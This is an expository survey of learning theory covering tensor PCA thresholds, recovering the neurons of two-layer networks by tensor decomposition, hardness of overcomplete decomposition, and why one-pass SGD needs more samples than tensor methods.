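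In *A Random Matrix Analysis of Symmetric Tensor Unfolding*, Szwagier, Mai and Goulart (2026) found the sharp constant in the threshold for one method, unfolding, when the noise is symmetric and k is even. This confirms Montanari and Richard's conjecture in that case. Their simulations agreed with the theory at dimensions as low as 20. If the noise is independent, a learner can first average the tensor over all orderings of its indices, which preserves the signal and makes the noise symmetric. For k = 4, this lowers the threshold from d² samples to d²/12. For odd k, Szwagier and colleagues have only a conjecture, which would put the threshold for k = 3 at about 0.24·d^(3/2), or 7,500 samples instead of 32,000 for d = 1,000.

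The larger change concerns local methods, which move step by step from a random start. Their best known threshold was d^(k−1). One of these methods, Langevin dynamics, is gradient ascent with random noise added at every moment, and the temperature sets the strength of the noise. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath had conjectured that Langevin dynamics at a fixed temperature fails below d^(k−1). In *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging*, Wei, Damian and Lee (2026) kept the same dynamics but used the average of all positions along the way as the output, instead of the final position.

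At a high temperature the position wanders over the whole sphere but is almost always near the equator. Random motion alone would make the average position zero. The gradient adds a slight push at each point, and over a long run these pushes add up to the gradient averaged over the sphere, which for k = 3 is a multiple of the partial trace. For odd k, the average position recovers w from d^((k+1)/2) samples, as the partial trace does. With d^(k/2) samples its overlap with w is d^(−1/4), and one-pass SGD on another d^(k/2) samples then recovers w. For even k the average is zero by symmetry, so Wei and colleagues average u·uᵀ instead and take the leading eigenvector.

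In October 2026, Das and Schramm removed the need for the further samples. Their algorithm runs Langevin dynamics at a high temperature, averages the positions, and restarts from the average at a lower temperature on the same tensor. For odd k, it reaches an overlap near 1 from about d^(k/2) samples. A second version does the same for every k ≥ 3. It appends a constant coordinate 1 to each position, averages the products of pairs of coordinates, and restarts from the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix, with the extra coordinate dropped. In both versions, the new start depends on the noise, so it might lie near one of the spurious maxima. For odd k, Das and Schramm showed that it depends on the noise only through the averaged gradient, which is independent of the rest of the noise because everything is Gaussian. They then compared the second run with one on a tensor that contains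 no signal, and showed that the noise does not overpower the signal before the overlap is large.

The conjecture about Langevin dynamics at a fixed temperature remains open, since both results depend on averaging. The new algorithm is also slow. For k = 3, the proof requires a first run whose length grows as d⁴, to approximate a vector that can be computed with d² additions by taking the partial trace.

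## Can tensor decomposition recover every neuron of a network?

A two-layer neural network with r neurons computes

f(x) = Σ_j a_j·σ(w_j·x + b_j).

Neuron j has a unit weight vector w_j, a bias b_j and an output weight a_j, and all neurons share one activation function σ. The network is a multi-index model, and in general the data determine only the hidden subspace of such a model. But a network is a sum of functions that each depend on a single projection of the input, and this structure is often enough to determine every weight vector.

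With Gaussian inputs and zero biases, the moments of the neurons simply add up:

E[y·He_k(x)] = E[σ(z)·He_k(z)]·Σ_j a_j·w_j⊗…⊗w_j.

Recovering the neurons requires splitting this sum into its r rank-one terms. In tensor PCA there is only one term, and the difficulty is noise. Here each term also makes the others harder to find, even when the tensor is exact.

### Why a matrix is not enough

Suppose two neurons have equal output weights and weight vectors e₁ and e₂, the first two coordinate directions. Up to a constant, their second-order moment is e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives u₁ = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and u₂ = (e₂ − e₁)/√2, but u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ is the same matrix, as it is for any other rotation within the plane. The second-order moment therefore determines the plane but not the two vectors.

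The third-order tensor e₁⊗e₁⊗e₁ + e₂⊗e₂⊗e₂ has a 1 in positions (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2) and zeros elsewhere. The same sum for u₁ and u₂ has 0.71 in positions (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2), (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1), and zeros elsewhere. Contracting the matrix and the first tensor with a unit vector at angle θ to e₁ shows where the difference comes from. The matrix gives cos²θ + sin²θ, which is 1 in every direction. The tensor gives cos³θ + sin³θ, which reaches its maximum only at e₁ and e₂.

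If σ(z) = z², no method can find the neurons, because both pairs compute the same function, x₁² + x₂².

### When is a decomposition unique?

A general third-order tensor of rank r is a sum of r terms u_j⊗v_j⊗w_j, where the three vectors in each term can differ. The tensor does not determine the order of the terms. It also does not determine the lengths of the individual vectors, since doubling u_j and halving v_j gives the same tensor. Here, a "unique" decomposition means one that is unique apart from these two ambiguities.

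Kruskal published the best-known condition for uniqueness in 1977. The Kruskal rank of a set of vectors is the largest number q such that every q of them are linearly independent. The decomposition is unique if the Kruskal ranks of the u's, the v's and the w's add up to at least 2r + 2. For a network the three sets are the same, so two non-parallel neurons meet the condition exactly, since 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Any larger set of linearly independent weight vectors exceeds it. If there are more neurons than input dimensions, weight vectors in general position have Kruskal rank d, and the condition becomes r ≤ 1.5d − 1.

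Uniqueness usually holds for many more terms. A d × d × d tensor has d³ entries and each term has 3d − 2 free numbers, so the entries can determine at most about d²/3 terms. According to *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025), recent results in algebraic geometry show that the decomposition is unique for almost all tensors with up to nearly this many terms. A network's tensor is symmetric, with only about d³/6 distinct entries and d numbers per term, so the same count gives a limit of about d²/6 neurons, or 167,000 for d = 1,000.

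### Jennrich's algorithm

Uniqueness does not supply a fast method, but one exists when the weight vectors are linearly independent, which requires r ≤ d. Harshman published it in 1970 and credited it to Robert Jennrich. For a symmetric tensor T = Σ_j λ_j·w_j⊗w_j⊗w_j with all λ_j non-zero, it works as follows:

1. Draw two random vectors g and h.
2. Compute the matrix M_g, whose entry (i, j) is Σ_l T_{ijl}·g_l, and the matrix M_h in the same way.
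3. Multiply M_g by the inverse of M_h (or by its pseudo-inverse, if r < d).
4. Find the eigenvectors of the product that have non-zero eigenvalues. These are the weight vectors.
5. Solve a system of linear equations for the λ_j.

Step 4 works because both matrices contain the same vectors with different coefficients. M_g is Σ_j λ_j(g·w_j)·w_jw_jᵀ, or WD_gWᵀ, where W has the weight vectors as columns and D_g is diagonal. Likewise M_h = WD_hWᵀ. When r = d, the product is

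M_g·M_h⁻¹ = W·(D_g·D_h⁻¹)·W⁻¹,

and the eigenvectors of a matrix in this form are the columns of W. The eigenvalues are the ratios (g·w_j)/(h·w_j). If no two weight vectors are parallel, these ratios are all different with probability one, so no rotation is left to choose.

For example, let w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with both coefficients equal to 1. If we choose g = (1, 0) and h = (1, 1) for convenience, the product has rows (1, −3/7) and (0, 3/7). Its eigenvectors are w₁ and w₂, with eigenvalues 1 and 3/7. The eigenvectors of M_g alone are perpendicular, so they cannot both be weight vectors.

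Janzamin, Ge and colleagues warn that the straightforward version is not very robust to noise. When two of the ratios are nearly equal, a small error in T can mix their eigenvectors.

The usual alternative is to make the neurons perpendicular and then run power iteration. This requires a matrix M = Σ_j c_j·w_jw_jᵀ with positive c_j, which can often be computed from the second-order moment. From M one computes a d × r matrix B such that BᵀMB is the identity. The vectors √c_j·Bᵀw_j are then perpendicular and have length one. Multiplying each index of T by B, a step known as *whitening*, gives an r × r × r tensor built from these vectors.

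Each step of power iteration on the whitened tensor squares the current vector's component along each hidden vector. If two hidden vectors have equal coefficients and the starting vector overlaps 1.2 times as much with one as with the other, the ratio of the overlaps grows to 1.4, 2.1, 4.3 and 18 in four steps. The starting vector therefore determines which neuron the iteration finds, and restarting from other points finds the others. Power iteration on a matrix returns the leading eigenvector from almost any start.

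### A network trained by decomposition

Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar (2015), in *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity*, turned this into a training method for two-layer networks that does not require Gaussian inputs. In place of the Hermite tensor they use the *score function* of the input density p(x),

S_k(x) = (−1)^k·∇^k p(x)/p(x),

where ∇^k p is the order-k tensor of all k-th partial derivatives. For a standard Gaussian this is He_k(x). If instead the coordinates are independent with density proportional to e^(−x⁴/4), the first-order score is the vector of cubes x_i³, and the learner would average y·x_i³ instead of y·x_i.

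Stein's lemma carries over as E[y·S_k(x)] = E[∇^k f(x)], provided that p and its derivatives vanish at the boundary. By the chain rule, every derivative of σ(w_j·x + b_j) brings out one more copy of w_j. Hence

E[y·S₃(x)] = Σ_j a_j·E[σ‴(w_j·x + b_j)]·w_j⊗w_j⊗w_j.

The method has four steps.

1. Average y·S₃(x) over the examples.
2. Decompose the resulting tensor by whitening and power iteration to get the weight vectors.
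3. Find the biases from a Fourier transform. Dividing each label by p(x) turns the average over the data into an ordinary integral, so the learner can estimate the network's Fourier transform at any frequency. Near the line through w_j, only neuron j contributes. Shifting a function changes the phase of its Fourier transform, so the phase gives b_j.
4. Compute the neurons' outputs on the data and fit the output weights by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

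The method requires the learner to know the input density, at least up to a constant factor. This is realistic when an experimenter chooses the inputs, but otherwise the learner has to estimate the density, which is hard in general. The density must also be smooth, which excludes inputs whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. With such inputs, the problem would include learning parities from noisy labels, which researchers believe is hard.

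The weight vectors must be linearly independent, so r ≤ d. Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar raise this limit to the order of d² by using higher moments and treating each product w_j⊗w_j as one vector with d² coordinates. The factors E[σ‴(w_j·x + b_j)] must also be nonzero. They are zero for ReLU neurons without biases on Gaussian inputs, because the ReLU has no degree-3 Hermite term. The analysis instead covers sigmoid-like activations with σ(z) = 1 − σ(−z).

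For Gaussian inputs and a prediction error of ε², the main term of the sample bound is

(r/ε²)·d³·s_max²/s_min⁶,

where s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest singular values of the matrix W. The last factor is 1 for perpendicular neurons. For two neurons with an overlap of 0.9 it is 1,900.

### A tensor estimate as the start of gradient descent

*Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2017) reduced the dependence on d from d³ to d, up to logarithmic factors. It assumes Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels and r ≤ d.

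Their saving comes from first using the second-order moment to estimate the subspace that the neurons span, which takes a number of examples proportional to d. The learner then projects the inputs onto this subspace and estimates a third-order tensor only there. With r = 5 and d = 1,000, this tensor has 125 entries instead of a billion. If the second- or third-order moment is zero, the learner uses the next non-zero moment and contracts its extra indices with a random vector. For ReLU neurons, the third-order moment is zero, so the third-order tensor comes from the fourth-order moment.

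Gradient descent on the squared loss then starts from the tensor estimate. Zhong and colleagues proved that the loss is strongly convex (it curves upward in every direction) in a region around the true weights, and the tensor estimate lies inside this region. The error of a moment estimate falls only as 1/√n, so reducing it from 0.1 to 0.001 by moments alone would take 10,000 times as many examples. Gradient descent shrinks the error by a constant factor at every step, because the true weights fit the noiseless labels exactly. The total number of examples is proportional to d·log(1/ε), times a polynomial in r and in a condition number of W. In the worst case that condition number is exponential in r.

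The convexity result holds for activations including the ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh, but the full guarantee needs an activation that is smooth and homogeneous, such as max(0, z)². The proof also uses fresh examples at every gradient step. *Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent* (2018) extended the approach to ReLU networks with noisy labels, where gradient descent converges quickly to within an error set by the noise.

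Zhong and colleagues ran experiments with five neurons and at most 100 input dimensions, and the number of examples needed for reliable recovery grew in proportion to the input dimension d. They also compared starting points using 10,000 examples with d = 10. Gradient descent converged fastest from the tensor estimate. It also converged from random hidden weights when the output weights were known, but it failed when both layers started at random.

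### A loss with no bad minima

Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, explained why plain gradient descent can fail, and changed the loss instead of the starting point. Suppose a network with weight vectors u_j and output weights α_j tries to learn one with w_j and a_j, without biases and with the same activation. For Gaussian inputs, the expected squared loss is

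Σ_k s_k²·‖Σ_j a_j·w_j^{⊗k} − Σ_j α_j·u_j^{⊗k}‖² + constant.

Here w^{⊗k} is the tensor product of k copies of w, the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries, and s_k is E[σ(z)·He_k(z)]/√k!. For a single neuron with output weight 1, the squared norm is 2(1 − m^k), which recovers the single-index loss. Minimising the squared loss thus amounts to decomposing a tensor of each order at once, using the same vectors u_j for every order.

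The combined problem has bad local minima. Ge and colleagues trained ReLU networks with as many neurons as the target, and the error stayed well above zero even though the labels had no noise and every step used new examples. Extra neurons seem to help in practice, which has led to research on over-parameterised decomposition by gradient descent.

Their first remedy was to keep only the k = 2 and k = 4 terms. They replaced the trained network's activation with the sum of its degree-2 and degree-4 Hermite terms and left the labels unchanged. Gradient descent then found the true weights in their experiments, but they could not prove that it always would.

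For the second remedy they did have a proof. It relies on the fact that averaging y·He_k(u·x) gives a multiple of Σ_j a_j(w_j·u)^k, so a learner can estimate many polynomials in the unknown overlaps w_i·u_j without knowing the w_i. They chose a loss whose expected value is, with positive constants C₁, C₂ and C₃,

C₁·Σ_i a_i Σ_{j≠l} (w_i·u_j)²(w_i·u_l)² − C₂·Σ_i a_i Σ_j (w_i·u_j)⁴ + C₃·Σ_j (|u_j|² − 1)².

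The C₁ term penalizes two trained neurons for overlapping with the same true neuron, which keeps the trained neurons from all converging on one target. By itself it has spurious minima when the largest output weight is more than twice the smallest. The C₂ term removes these by rewarding each u_j for lining up with a single w_i. The C₃ term keeps the length of each u_j close to one.

With suitable constants, every local minimum of this loss is a global minimum and gives the true weights, up to order, sign and a small error in length. At every saddle point, some direction leads clearly downhill. Stochastic gradient descent therefore reaches the true weights in polynomial time from any starting point, and linear regression then recovers the output weights. Ge and colleagues give the sample size only as an unspecified polynomial in d and 1/ε. They assume linearly independent weight vectors, positive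 output weights and a non-zero degree-4 Hermite term, which the ReLU has.

### How many neurons are too many?

Most of these guarantees need r ≤ d. Wider networks require decompositions with more terms than dimensions. For third-order tensors, the decomposition can be unique with far more terms than the known fast algorithms can handle. *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* (Kothari, Moitra and Wein, 2024) raised the limit for vectors in general position from 4d/3 terms to just under 2d, for tensors with three different vectors in each term. Algorithms that assume random vectors can handle many more terms.

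| Terms in a d × d × d tensor | For d = 1,000 | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| up to d | 1,000 | Jennrich's algorithm, for linearly independent vectors |
| up to about 2d | 2,000 | fast algorithm for vectors in general position |
| up to about d^(3/2) | 32,000 | fast algorithms for random vectors |
| up to about d²/3 | 333,000 | unique, but no known fast algorithm |

Mondelli and Montanari (2018), in *On the Connection Between Learning Two-Layer Neural Networks and Tensor Decomposition*, derived a limit on learning networks from this gap. They consider Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels, a cubic activation σ(z) = c₀ + c₁z + c₃z³, and between d^(3/2) and d² neurons with random weight vectors and output weights equal to 1. They assume that when a tensor has more than about d^(3/2) random components, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a vector with a fixed positive overlap with any of them.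 Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can output a network of the same form that predicts better than the constant E[y], no matter how many examples it has.

The cubic part of the label is c₃ times the contraction of T = Σ_j w_j⊗w_j⊗w_j with three copies of x. T also determines the linear part, because its partial trace is Σ_j w_j. Anyone who has T can therefore generate unlimited training data, and a fast learning algorithm that recovered any of the neurons from such data would also be a fast algorithm for decomposing T. Mondelli and Montanari then proved that a network whose weight vectors are all nearly perpendicular to the true ones has an error close to the variance of the labels, which is the error of always predicting their mean.

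Predicting the label is easier than finding the neurons. The label is a cubic polynomial in x, so least squares over all cubic polynomials recovers it exactly from about d³/6 noiseless examples, in polynomial time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the hardness of finding the r neurons, because the regression returns only the polynomial's coefficients.

The cubic activation is also an unfavourable case because it produces no moments above the third order. ReLU networks have a fourth-order moment, and Kothari and colleagues note that fast algorithms can decompose fourth-order tensors with a number of terms proportional to d², even for vectors in general position. However, estimating a fourth-order moment accurately takes more data than estimating a third-order one.

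Mondelli and Montanari's assumption remains unproved, but as of late 2026 no published algorithm seems to have gone beyond d^(3/2) terms for random third-order tensors. The best evidence for the assumption is in *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials* (Wein, 2022), which studies algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials in the tensor's entries, a class that includes most spectral methods. In a variant of the problem where one term is slightly larger than the others, these polynomials can estimate the largest term when r is well below d^(3/2) and fail when r is well above it.

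This evidence does not quite match the assumption, which concerns an exact tensor. Wein counts the result as evidence only when the tensor contains some noise, because the largest term of an exact tensor can sometimes be found by a trick. In Wein's variant, all the vectors have entries ±1 and the largest term has coefficient 1 + δ. The other terms sum to a tensor of whole numbers, so when δ is not a whole number, the fractional part of the full tensor reveals the largest term.

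Algebraic algorithms exploit exact tensors, so they are the natural place to look for a counterexample, but so far they handle far fewer than d^(3/2) terms. The algebraic algorithm of Kothari and colleagues works only up to 2d terms. They also proved a limit for a wider family of methods, which rearrange the tensor into a matrix using polynomial formulas of fixed degree and infer the number of terms from the matrix's rank. If each term must add the same amount to that rank, these methods cannot handle more than a constant multiple of d terms.

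## Why does one-pass gradient descent need so many samples?

Gradient descent on a neural network never builds a tensor, yet near a random start it works like power iteration on a noisy one. The simplest case is a single neuron σ(u·x) with a unit weight vector u and the correct link σ. One-pass SGD processes each example (x, y) in four steps:

1. Compute the output σ(u·x).
2. Compute the gradient, with respect to u, of the *correlation loss* 1 − y·σ(u·x), and remove its component along u.
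3. Move u against the gradient by a step size η, and rescale u to length one.
4. Discard the example.

Squared error leads to the same average step, up to a factor of 2. Expanding (y − σ(u·x))² gives y² − 2y·σ(u·x) + σ(u·x)². The average of the last term is the same for every unit vector u because Gaussian inputs have the same distribution in every direction.

### Each step is a small power iteration

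Expanding σ in Hermite polynomials turns the average correlation between labels and outputs into a sum of tensor contractions:

(1/n) Σ_i y_i·σ(u·x_i) = Σ_k c_k·⟨T_k, u⊗…⊗u⟩, where T_k = (1/n) Σ_i y_i·He_k(x_i).

The angle brackets stand for T_k contracted with k copies of u. The coefficients c₁ to c_(p−1) are zero, so the lowest non-constant term contains T_p, whose expected value is a multiple of w⊗…⊗w. The expected value of term k is proportional to m^k, so near the equator the higher terms add little signal. So to leading order, training the neuron means maximising ⟨T_p, u⊗…⊗u⟩, the score in tensor PCA.

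Power iteration replaces u with the rescaled gradient of this score, while gradient descent adds a small multiple of the gradient to u. For the quadratic link, the two methods match exactly. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) note in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* that gradient descent on the sphere with tiny steps and the whole data set is a power method on the matrix (2/n) Σ y_i x_i x_iᵀ.

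In one-pass SGD, the tensor at each step comes from a single example, so it is almost entirely noise, but the noise is new at every step. The heuristic calculation for power iteration had to assume this, whereas it is true for one-pass SGD.

### Where the powers of the overlap come from

Let z = w·x be the hidden projection. The neuron receives u·x, which can be written as

u·x = m·z + √(1 − m²)·ξ,

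where ξ is a standard Gaussian independent of z. Only the first part has anything to do with the label. Averaging He₂(u·x) = (u·x)² − 1 over ξ gives m²z² + (1 − m²) − 1, or m²·He₂(z). In the same way He_k(u·x) averages to m^k·He_k(z), a fact that Bruna and Hsu use to derive the loss. If σ has mean square 1, the expected correlation loss is therefore

1 − Σ_k c_k²·k!·m^k.

No coefficient in the sum is negative, so the expected loss decreases as m goes from 0 to 1, and that half of the sphere has no bad local minima. The difficulty is the flat saddle at m = 0, where the first p − 1 derivatives of the loss in m are all zero.

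For even p, a start with negative overlap leads to −w instead of w, which is harmless when the two give the same labels. For odd p, the expected gradient pushes a start with negative overlap up towards the equator, where it stalls. Half of all random starts have negative overlap, but a learner can run the algorithm from both a random start u and −u, one of which has positive overlap.

### Signal against noise

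The following calculation, from Damian and colleagues, gives the number of examples. Let v be the step direction for one example, before multiplying by η. It is y·σ′(u·x)·x with its component along u removed. Two averages matter:

- the component of v along w, which is the signal, is about m^(p−1) near the equator;
- the squared length of v is about d, because x has d coordinates of variance 1.

Both hold up to constants. After the step and the rescaling, the overlap is

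(m + η·v·w) / √(1 + η²|v|²) ≈ m + η·v·w − ½η²|v|²·m.

On average the step thus adds η·m^(p−1) and loses ½η²·d·m. The loss arises because the step moves u mostly sideways, in directions unrelated to w, and rescaling then shrinks the part of u that lies along w. The gain is largest at η = m^(p−2)/d, where it equals ½m^(2p−3)/d. Treating the number of examples t as continuous and dropping the ½,

dm/dt = m^(2p−3)/d.

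For p = 1, the overlap m satisfies m² = 1/d + 2t/d and reaches 1 after about d/2 examples. For p = 2, the overlap grows exponentially, as e^(t/d)/√d, and reaches 1 after (d/2)·log d examples. For p = 3, 1/m² starts at d and falls by 2/d per example, so the overlap reaches 1 after about d²/2 examples. In general, for p ≥ 3, the number of examples needed grows as d^(p−1). The table applies these solutions to d = 1,000. Constants that depend on the link would change the numbers.

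| p | Examples from m = 1/√d to 1 | First doubling of m | From m = 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2 | 375 |
| 2 | 3,500 | 690 | 690 |
| 3 | 500,000 | 375,000 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 250 million | 234 million | 3,750 |

For p = 3, three quarters of the examples go into raising the overlap from 0.03 to 0.06.

The best step size η depends on m, which the learner does not know. A fixed step of about d^(−p/2), the best value at a random start when p ≥ 2, gives the same power of d in the number of samples. A larger fixed step fails, partly because each example pushes the overlap up or down by a random amount of about η. For p = 3 and d = 1,000, the signal at the start is η/1,000 per step. After t steps the signal adds up to ηt/1,000 and the random pushes to about η√t, so the two are equal after about a million steps, or d². By then the random pushes have moved the overlap by about 1,000η. With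 η = d^(−3/2) this is 0.03, the size of the initial overlap, and a much larger η would erase the initial overlap.

Dudeja and Hsu's two-step method uses the same gradient as SGD but needs d^p examples, d times as many. Its first step discards the starting vector, so the signal has to exceed the length of the noise in that one step. SGD keeps the starting vector and only has to increase its overlap with the hidden direction a little at a time.

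### Search and descent

Ben Arous and colleagues divide a run into a search phase, which ends at weak recovery, and a descent phase. During the search, the overlap moves largely at random. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, explain why. The gradient for a single neuron is a number times the input, so after many steps the weight vector is its starting value plus a linear combination of inputs. If the coefficients were constants, this combination would be a Gaussian random walk with no preferred direction, and its overlap with w would stay around 1/√d. The actual coefficients depend on the labels, but while the overlap is near zero, this dependence is for a long time too weak to matter.

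In the descent phase the noise averages out. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that, starting from any fixed positive overlap, the path follows gradient descent on the expected loss more and more closely as d grows. They also tested both phases in dimension 3,000. From random starts, they used 100 examples per dimension for the link z² and 30,000 per dimension, or 90 million in total, for z³ − 3z. The search used almost all of this data, and runs left the equator at quite different times. When they started from an overlap of 0.5, with 500 examples per dimension available, the runs converged quickly for both links, and the four runs for each link nearly coincided with the predicted curve.

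### The theorem and its conditions

The heuristic rates are close to those Ben Arous and colleagues proved. In the table, "fails" means the overlap stays near zero for the whole run, and "succeeds" means the final overlap tends to 1.

| p | Fails if n is far below | Succeeds if n is far above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | d |
| 2 | d log d | d (log d)² |
| 3 or more | d^(p−1) | d^(p−1) (log d)² |

The theorem also applies beyond index models. It requires that the expected loss depend on u only through the overlap and decrease as the overlap rises from 0 to 1, and that the gradient noise have the size assumed above. Tensor PCA with an order-k tensor has exponent k, so one-pass SGD needs d^(k−1) samples, which is also the threshold for power iteration from a random start. For data from two Gaussian clusters centred at w and −w, the exponent depends on how many points each cluster contains. If the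 numbers differ, the mean of the data is a nonzero multiple of w and the exponent is 1. If they are equal, the mean is zero and the exponent is 2.

The theorem's conditions limit how far it applies to practice. The algorithm rescales u to length one after every step, and the positive result requires a step size well between 1/n and 1/√(nd). With smaller steps, n of them can't cover the distance to w, and with larger steps, the random pushes overwhelm the initial overlap. For p ≥ 3, the lower bound in the table also assumes steps no larger than about 1/√(nd). For steps of up to 1/d, Ben Arous and colleagues proved only that SGD fails below d^(p/2) examples. Barzilai and Shamir have since proved a lower bound of order d^(p−1), up to logarithms, for standard SGD, with larger steps and no rescaling.

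The positive result also requires knowing the link, or at least having a good guess at it. If the neuron's link differs from the data's, the expected loss contains products of the two links' Hermite coefficients instead of squares, and some products can be negative. Ben Arous and colleagues give an example in which the loss is −m² + m⁴ plus a constant. SGD escapes the equator in about d log d examples, up to another logarithmic factor, but then settles at m = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, the minimum of this loss. If the first non-zero product is negative instead, the equator itself is a local minimum and SGD does not leave it in any polynomial number of steps.

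The lower bound describes this one algorithm, and small changes can get around it:

- SGD on a smoothed version of the same loss needs about d^(p/2) examples, as Damian and colleagues proved.
- For a truncated quadratic link, Kovačević and colleagues showed that one-pass SGD needs d log d examples while gradient descent that reuses the full data set needs only about d.
- Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, first recover the d^(p−1) rate for one-pass SGD, and then let the neuron have an output weight. The algorithm updates the output weight on each example before using the same example to update u. For z³ − 3z, and a large enough step on the output weight, the requirement drops from about d² to about d, up to logarithms.

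### Depth can play the role of the exponent

Real networks have several layers that learn at the same time. In *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (July 2026), Bruna analyses SGD on a target with several layers. With two layers, the input is a d × d Gaussian matrix, which one can picture as an image cut into d patches of d numbers each. The first layer applies the same single-index function φ(w₁·x) to every patch x. The d outputs form a vector z, and the second layer applies another single-index function φ(w₂·z) to it. With K layers, the input is an order-K tensor with d^K entries, and there are K hidden directions with d coordinates each.

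If φ is the identity, the label is the input tensor contracted with w₁⊗…⊗w_K. Bruna assumes that φ has a non-zero mean slope κ, so that on its own it has information exponent 1, and that no coordinate of a hidden direction is much larger than 1/√d. The average of the label times the input is then

κ^K·w₁⊗…⊗w_K + a correction of size about 1/√d,

so the hidden directions again sit in a rank-one tensor. Each layer j of the trained network has its own overlap m_j. Near the start, m_j grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other K − 1 overlaps, because the signal for one layer has to pass through all the others. At a random start this product is about d^(−(K−1)/2), the same as for a single neuron with p = K.

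Bruna proved that one-pass SGD on the correlation loss, with all layers training together, recovers every direction from about d^(K−1) samples, up to logarithmic factors. The result holds from a favourable initialization, which occurs with a probability that does not shrink with d. Tensor unfolding needs about d^(K/2) samples, with K/2 rounded up, so by these bounds SGD needs more samples only when K ≥ 4. Under further conditions on φ, Bruna also showed that shallow networks need a width that is a power of d, with an exponent that grows as the allowed error shrinks, so they can't simply replace the deep network.

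The correction term made the proof difficult. For K = 3 and d = 1,000, it has size 0.03 while the signal at the start is 0.001, so a bound on its size alone would not show whether the overlaps grow. Bruna expanded the correction into a small number of rank-one terms and showed that its effect on the overlaps is only of order d^(−K/2).

The choice of loss also matters here, unlike for a single neuron. The second layer receives the outputs of the first, which are not Gaussian, so the mean square of the network's output varies slightly with the weights. Under squared error this variation adds a gradient of about 1/√d that carries no information about the hidden directions, and for K > 2 it is much larger than the signal. With two layers the signal is also about 1/√d. For that case, Dai and Bruna proved in a companion paper, also titled *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*, that one-pass SGD with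 squared error reaches weak recovery from a random start in about d(log d)² samples, and an overlap of 1 − ε after about d·log(1/ε) more. If φ has a higher exponent, their proof fails because the error from the non-Gaussian features exceeds the signal at the start, and SGD did not learn in their simulations.

### What happens perpendicular to the hidden directions

The part of a single neuron's weight vector perpendicular to w only reduces its overlap with w, but in a wide network the perpendicular parts also affect the predictions. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, 2026) splits each neuron's weight vector into a part inside the hidden subspace and a perpendicular part, and tracks both through one-pass SGD on squared error, with the width and the number of steps growing in proportion to d.

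At each step, the perpendicular parts of all neurons move along the same random vector, the perpendicular part of the current input. Neuron i moves by a multiple v_i of this vector, where v_i contains the network's prediction error on that example. This error is common to all neurons and depends on the hidden projections, so their movements are partly coordinated. Over many steps the perpendicular parts become correlated instead of following separate random walks. The correlation produces a few outlying eigenvalues, or spikes, in the matrix of their inner products.

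With d = 1,000, a tanh link and a ReLU network, the largest eigenvalue was about 63, while the upper edge of the spectrum at the start of training was 4. The spikes make the network's predictions more variable, because averaging over neurons does not cancel the errors they share. In simulations, networks generalised better when Demir and Doğan froze the directions of the perpendicular parts at their random starting values. Freezing them requires knowing the hidden subspace, so it is a diagnostic rather than a training method. The proofs assume smooth, bounded activations, which excludes the ReLU.

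The tanh link has exponent 1, and this analysis uses a number of steps proportional to d. For a single neuron and a link of exponent 2 or more, one-pass SGD would still be near the equator after that many steps.

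## Can gradient methods match the best tensor algorithms?

For an information exponent p of 3 or more, one-pass SGD needs about d^(p−1) samples, while tensor unfolding needs only about d^(p/2). Gradient methods can also reach d^(p/2) if the learner changes the loss, the output or the starting point. Most of these changes effectively average the gradient over many directions, which reduces the noise more than the signal.

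### Smoothing in tensor PCA

Smoothing a function means replacing its value at each point by its average over random points nearby. Anandkumar, Deng and colleagues (2016), in *Homotopy Analysis for Tensor PCA*, applied this to the score of an order-3 tensor. They added a Gaussian vector, with standard deviation t in each coordinate, to the unit vector u. If T is symmetric, the smoothed score is exactly

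⟨T, u⊗u⊗u⟩ + 3t²·(v·u),

where v is the partial trace of T. Terms with one or three copies of the Gaussian vector average to zero, and terms with two copies sum T over a repeated index. Smoothing therefore adds a linear function, whose only maximum on the sphere is at v/|v|. When t is large, this function dominates the cubic score and its many spurious maxima.

A *homotopy method* maximises a heavily smoothed function, then follows the maximum while reducing the smoothing radius t to zero. Anandkumar and colleagues found that the intermediate values of t are unnecessary. The smoothed function has one maximum when t is above a threshold and can have several below it, one of them close to w. This result rests on an independence conjecture that they call plausible. They therefore go directly from infinite smoothing to none, which means starting power iteration at the partial trace.

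Their guarantee for this algorithm does not depend on the conjecture. Power iteration uses the same noise at every step, so they add Gaussian noise in a pattern that turns T into s tensors with independent noise, one for each of s steps. Each tensor has s times the noise variance, the same increase as from splitting the samples into s batches. This increase is small because s grows only as log log d.

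Biroli, Cammarota and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019), in *How to iron out rough landscapes and get optimal performances*, extended the idea to tensors of any order k. Their algorithm, *averaged gradient descent*, works as follows for odd k:

1. Place a centre point at the middle of the sphere.
2. Draw R random points on the sphere around the centre, and compute the gradient at each.
3. Move the centre along the average gradient, and return to step 2.

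As the centre moves outward, the R points get closer to it. When the centre reaches the sphere, the points all coincide and the algorithm becomes ordinary gradient descent. For even k, the gradients at u and −u cancel, so the first steps use an eigenvector of the averaged Hessian instead.

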